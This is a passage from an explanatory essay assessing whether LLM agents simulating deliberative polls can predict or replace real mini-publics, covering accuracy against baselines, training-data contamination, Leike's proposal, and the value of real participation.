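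Researchers have also compared simulations with too few real polls. In the Shin-Kori poll, the balance between the sides barely moved, so the test mainly showed whether a simulation would produce a shift that didn't happen. A comparison with the Australian poll on a republic, where support rose by 16 points, would show whether a simulation could reproduce a real shift. Flechtner's study covers 12 topics, but it compares how consistent and varied the opinions were and doesn't show whether agents and people moved toward the same policies.

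Stronger models may also do better. Jang and colleagues switched off reasoning in all six debating models and used stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, only to judge the transcripts. However, Flechtner included models with reasoning switched on, and Umbelino and Veri found no consistent improvement from reasoning models, so there is some evidence that reasoning alone won't solve the problem.

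Leike proposed training models on records of real people deliberating, but these experiments used models as their makers had released them. Such training could teach a model how often people change their minds and which arguments move them. The results are therefore evidence against using off-the-shelf models as a substitute for a public, but much weaker evidence against Leike's proposal. He did warn that it would be technically hard to get simulated people to learn about a new topic and change their minds as they discussed it.

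Developers could test a trained model by measuring how well it imitates the recorded conversations, or by asking the original participants whether it represents them well. Leike preferred to check whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones, although this costs the most. The Korean results support his preference, since the agents produced plausible discussions but still reached the wrong conclusions.

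### Forecasting opinion changes without a debate

If researchers only want to know how a deliberative poll would turn out, they may not need to simulate a discussion. They could give a model the proposal, the booklet and the results of the first survey, and ask it to predict the final result. This would avoid some of the problems with agents, such as their sensitivity to being reminded of their own position.

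Past polls are a poor test of such forecasts because their results may be in the models' training data. All six models in the Korean study could already reproduce the Shin-Kori panel's recommendation, so a correct "forecast" from any of them would not show that it could predict an outcome. Researchers would need to record the predictions before a new poll takes place.

The simulations would also need to be compared with simple predictions, to show whether they improve on a basic calculation. The easiest prediction is that opinion won't change, which was more accurate than every simulation of the Shin-Kori debates. A slightly better one might assume that support for each proposal will change by the average amount for similar proposals in earlier polls.

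*DeliberationBench* gives some evidence that the direction of opinion change is partly predictable, since real people who talked to chatbots tended to move the same way as people in earlier deliberative polls. But people would have no chance to reject a forecast of their views, just as they have no chance to reject an informed opinion imputed to them.

### Whether an accurate simulation could replace participation

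If a future simulation could predict the results of every deliberative poll almost perfectly, a government could use it to find out what a mini-public would recommend without convening one. But the simulation would not serve some of the purposes of convening a mini-public.

Part of a mini-public's authority comes from members of the public having had a chance to be chosen, speak and object. A simulation, however accurate, gives nobody that chance. Similarly, a perfect exit poll would match the official count, but a country that replaced voting with polls would deprive its citizens of the chance to take part in the decision.

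Taking part in deliberation also changes people, as participants' lasting interest in politics after America in One Room showed. A simulation would not change the public. People would get no practice explaining a view to someone who disagrees, and no one could tell friends and colleagues afterward how the discussion went.

These objections are strongest when the simulation would replace a real assembly. Leike had in mind the many smaller decisions that AI companies now make on their own, such as how a chatbot should answer a politically sensitive question. In his plan, users could press a button to object to an answer, read the simulated deliberation about it, and join in. If the result went against the chatbot's answer, they could send it to a person for review. Nobody is likely to convene a citizens' assembly about one answer, so it is fairer to compare the simulation with a policy written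 by a company's employees.

For those decisions, accuracy is a bigger concern than lost participation, and current simulations haven't been shown to be accurate. A company could end up making its model's own opinions look as if the public had approved them. Leike also noted that nobody would be responsible for a bad decision, since no person would have made it.

Simulated debates may still be useful for finding arguments. In the Korean debates about the environment and the birth rate, GPT-6-sol agents averaged 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 by the end, and about three-quarters gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest that people could use such debates to explore a disagreement, although they could not check whether the agents' arguments covered those that real people make. Organisers of a real mini-public could check this by comparing the simulated arguments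 with those its members raise, and could add any good arguments they had missed to the next booklet.
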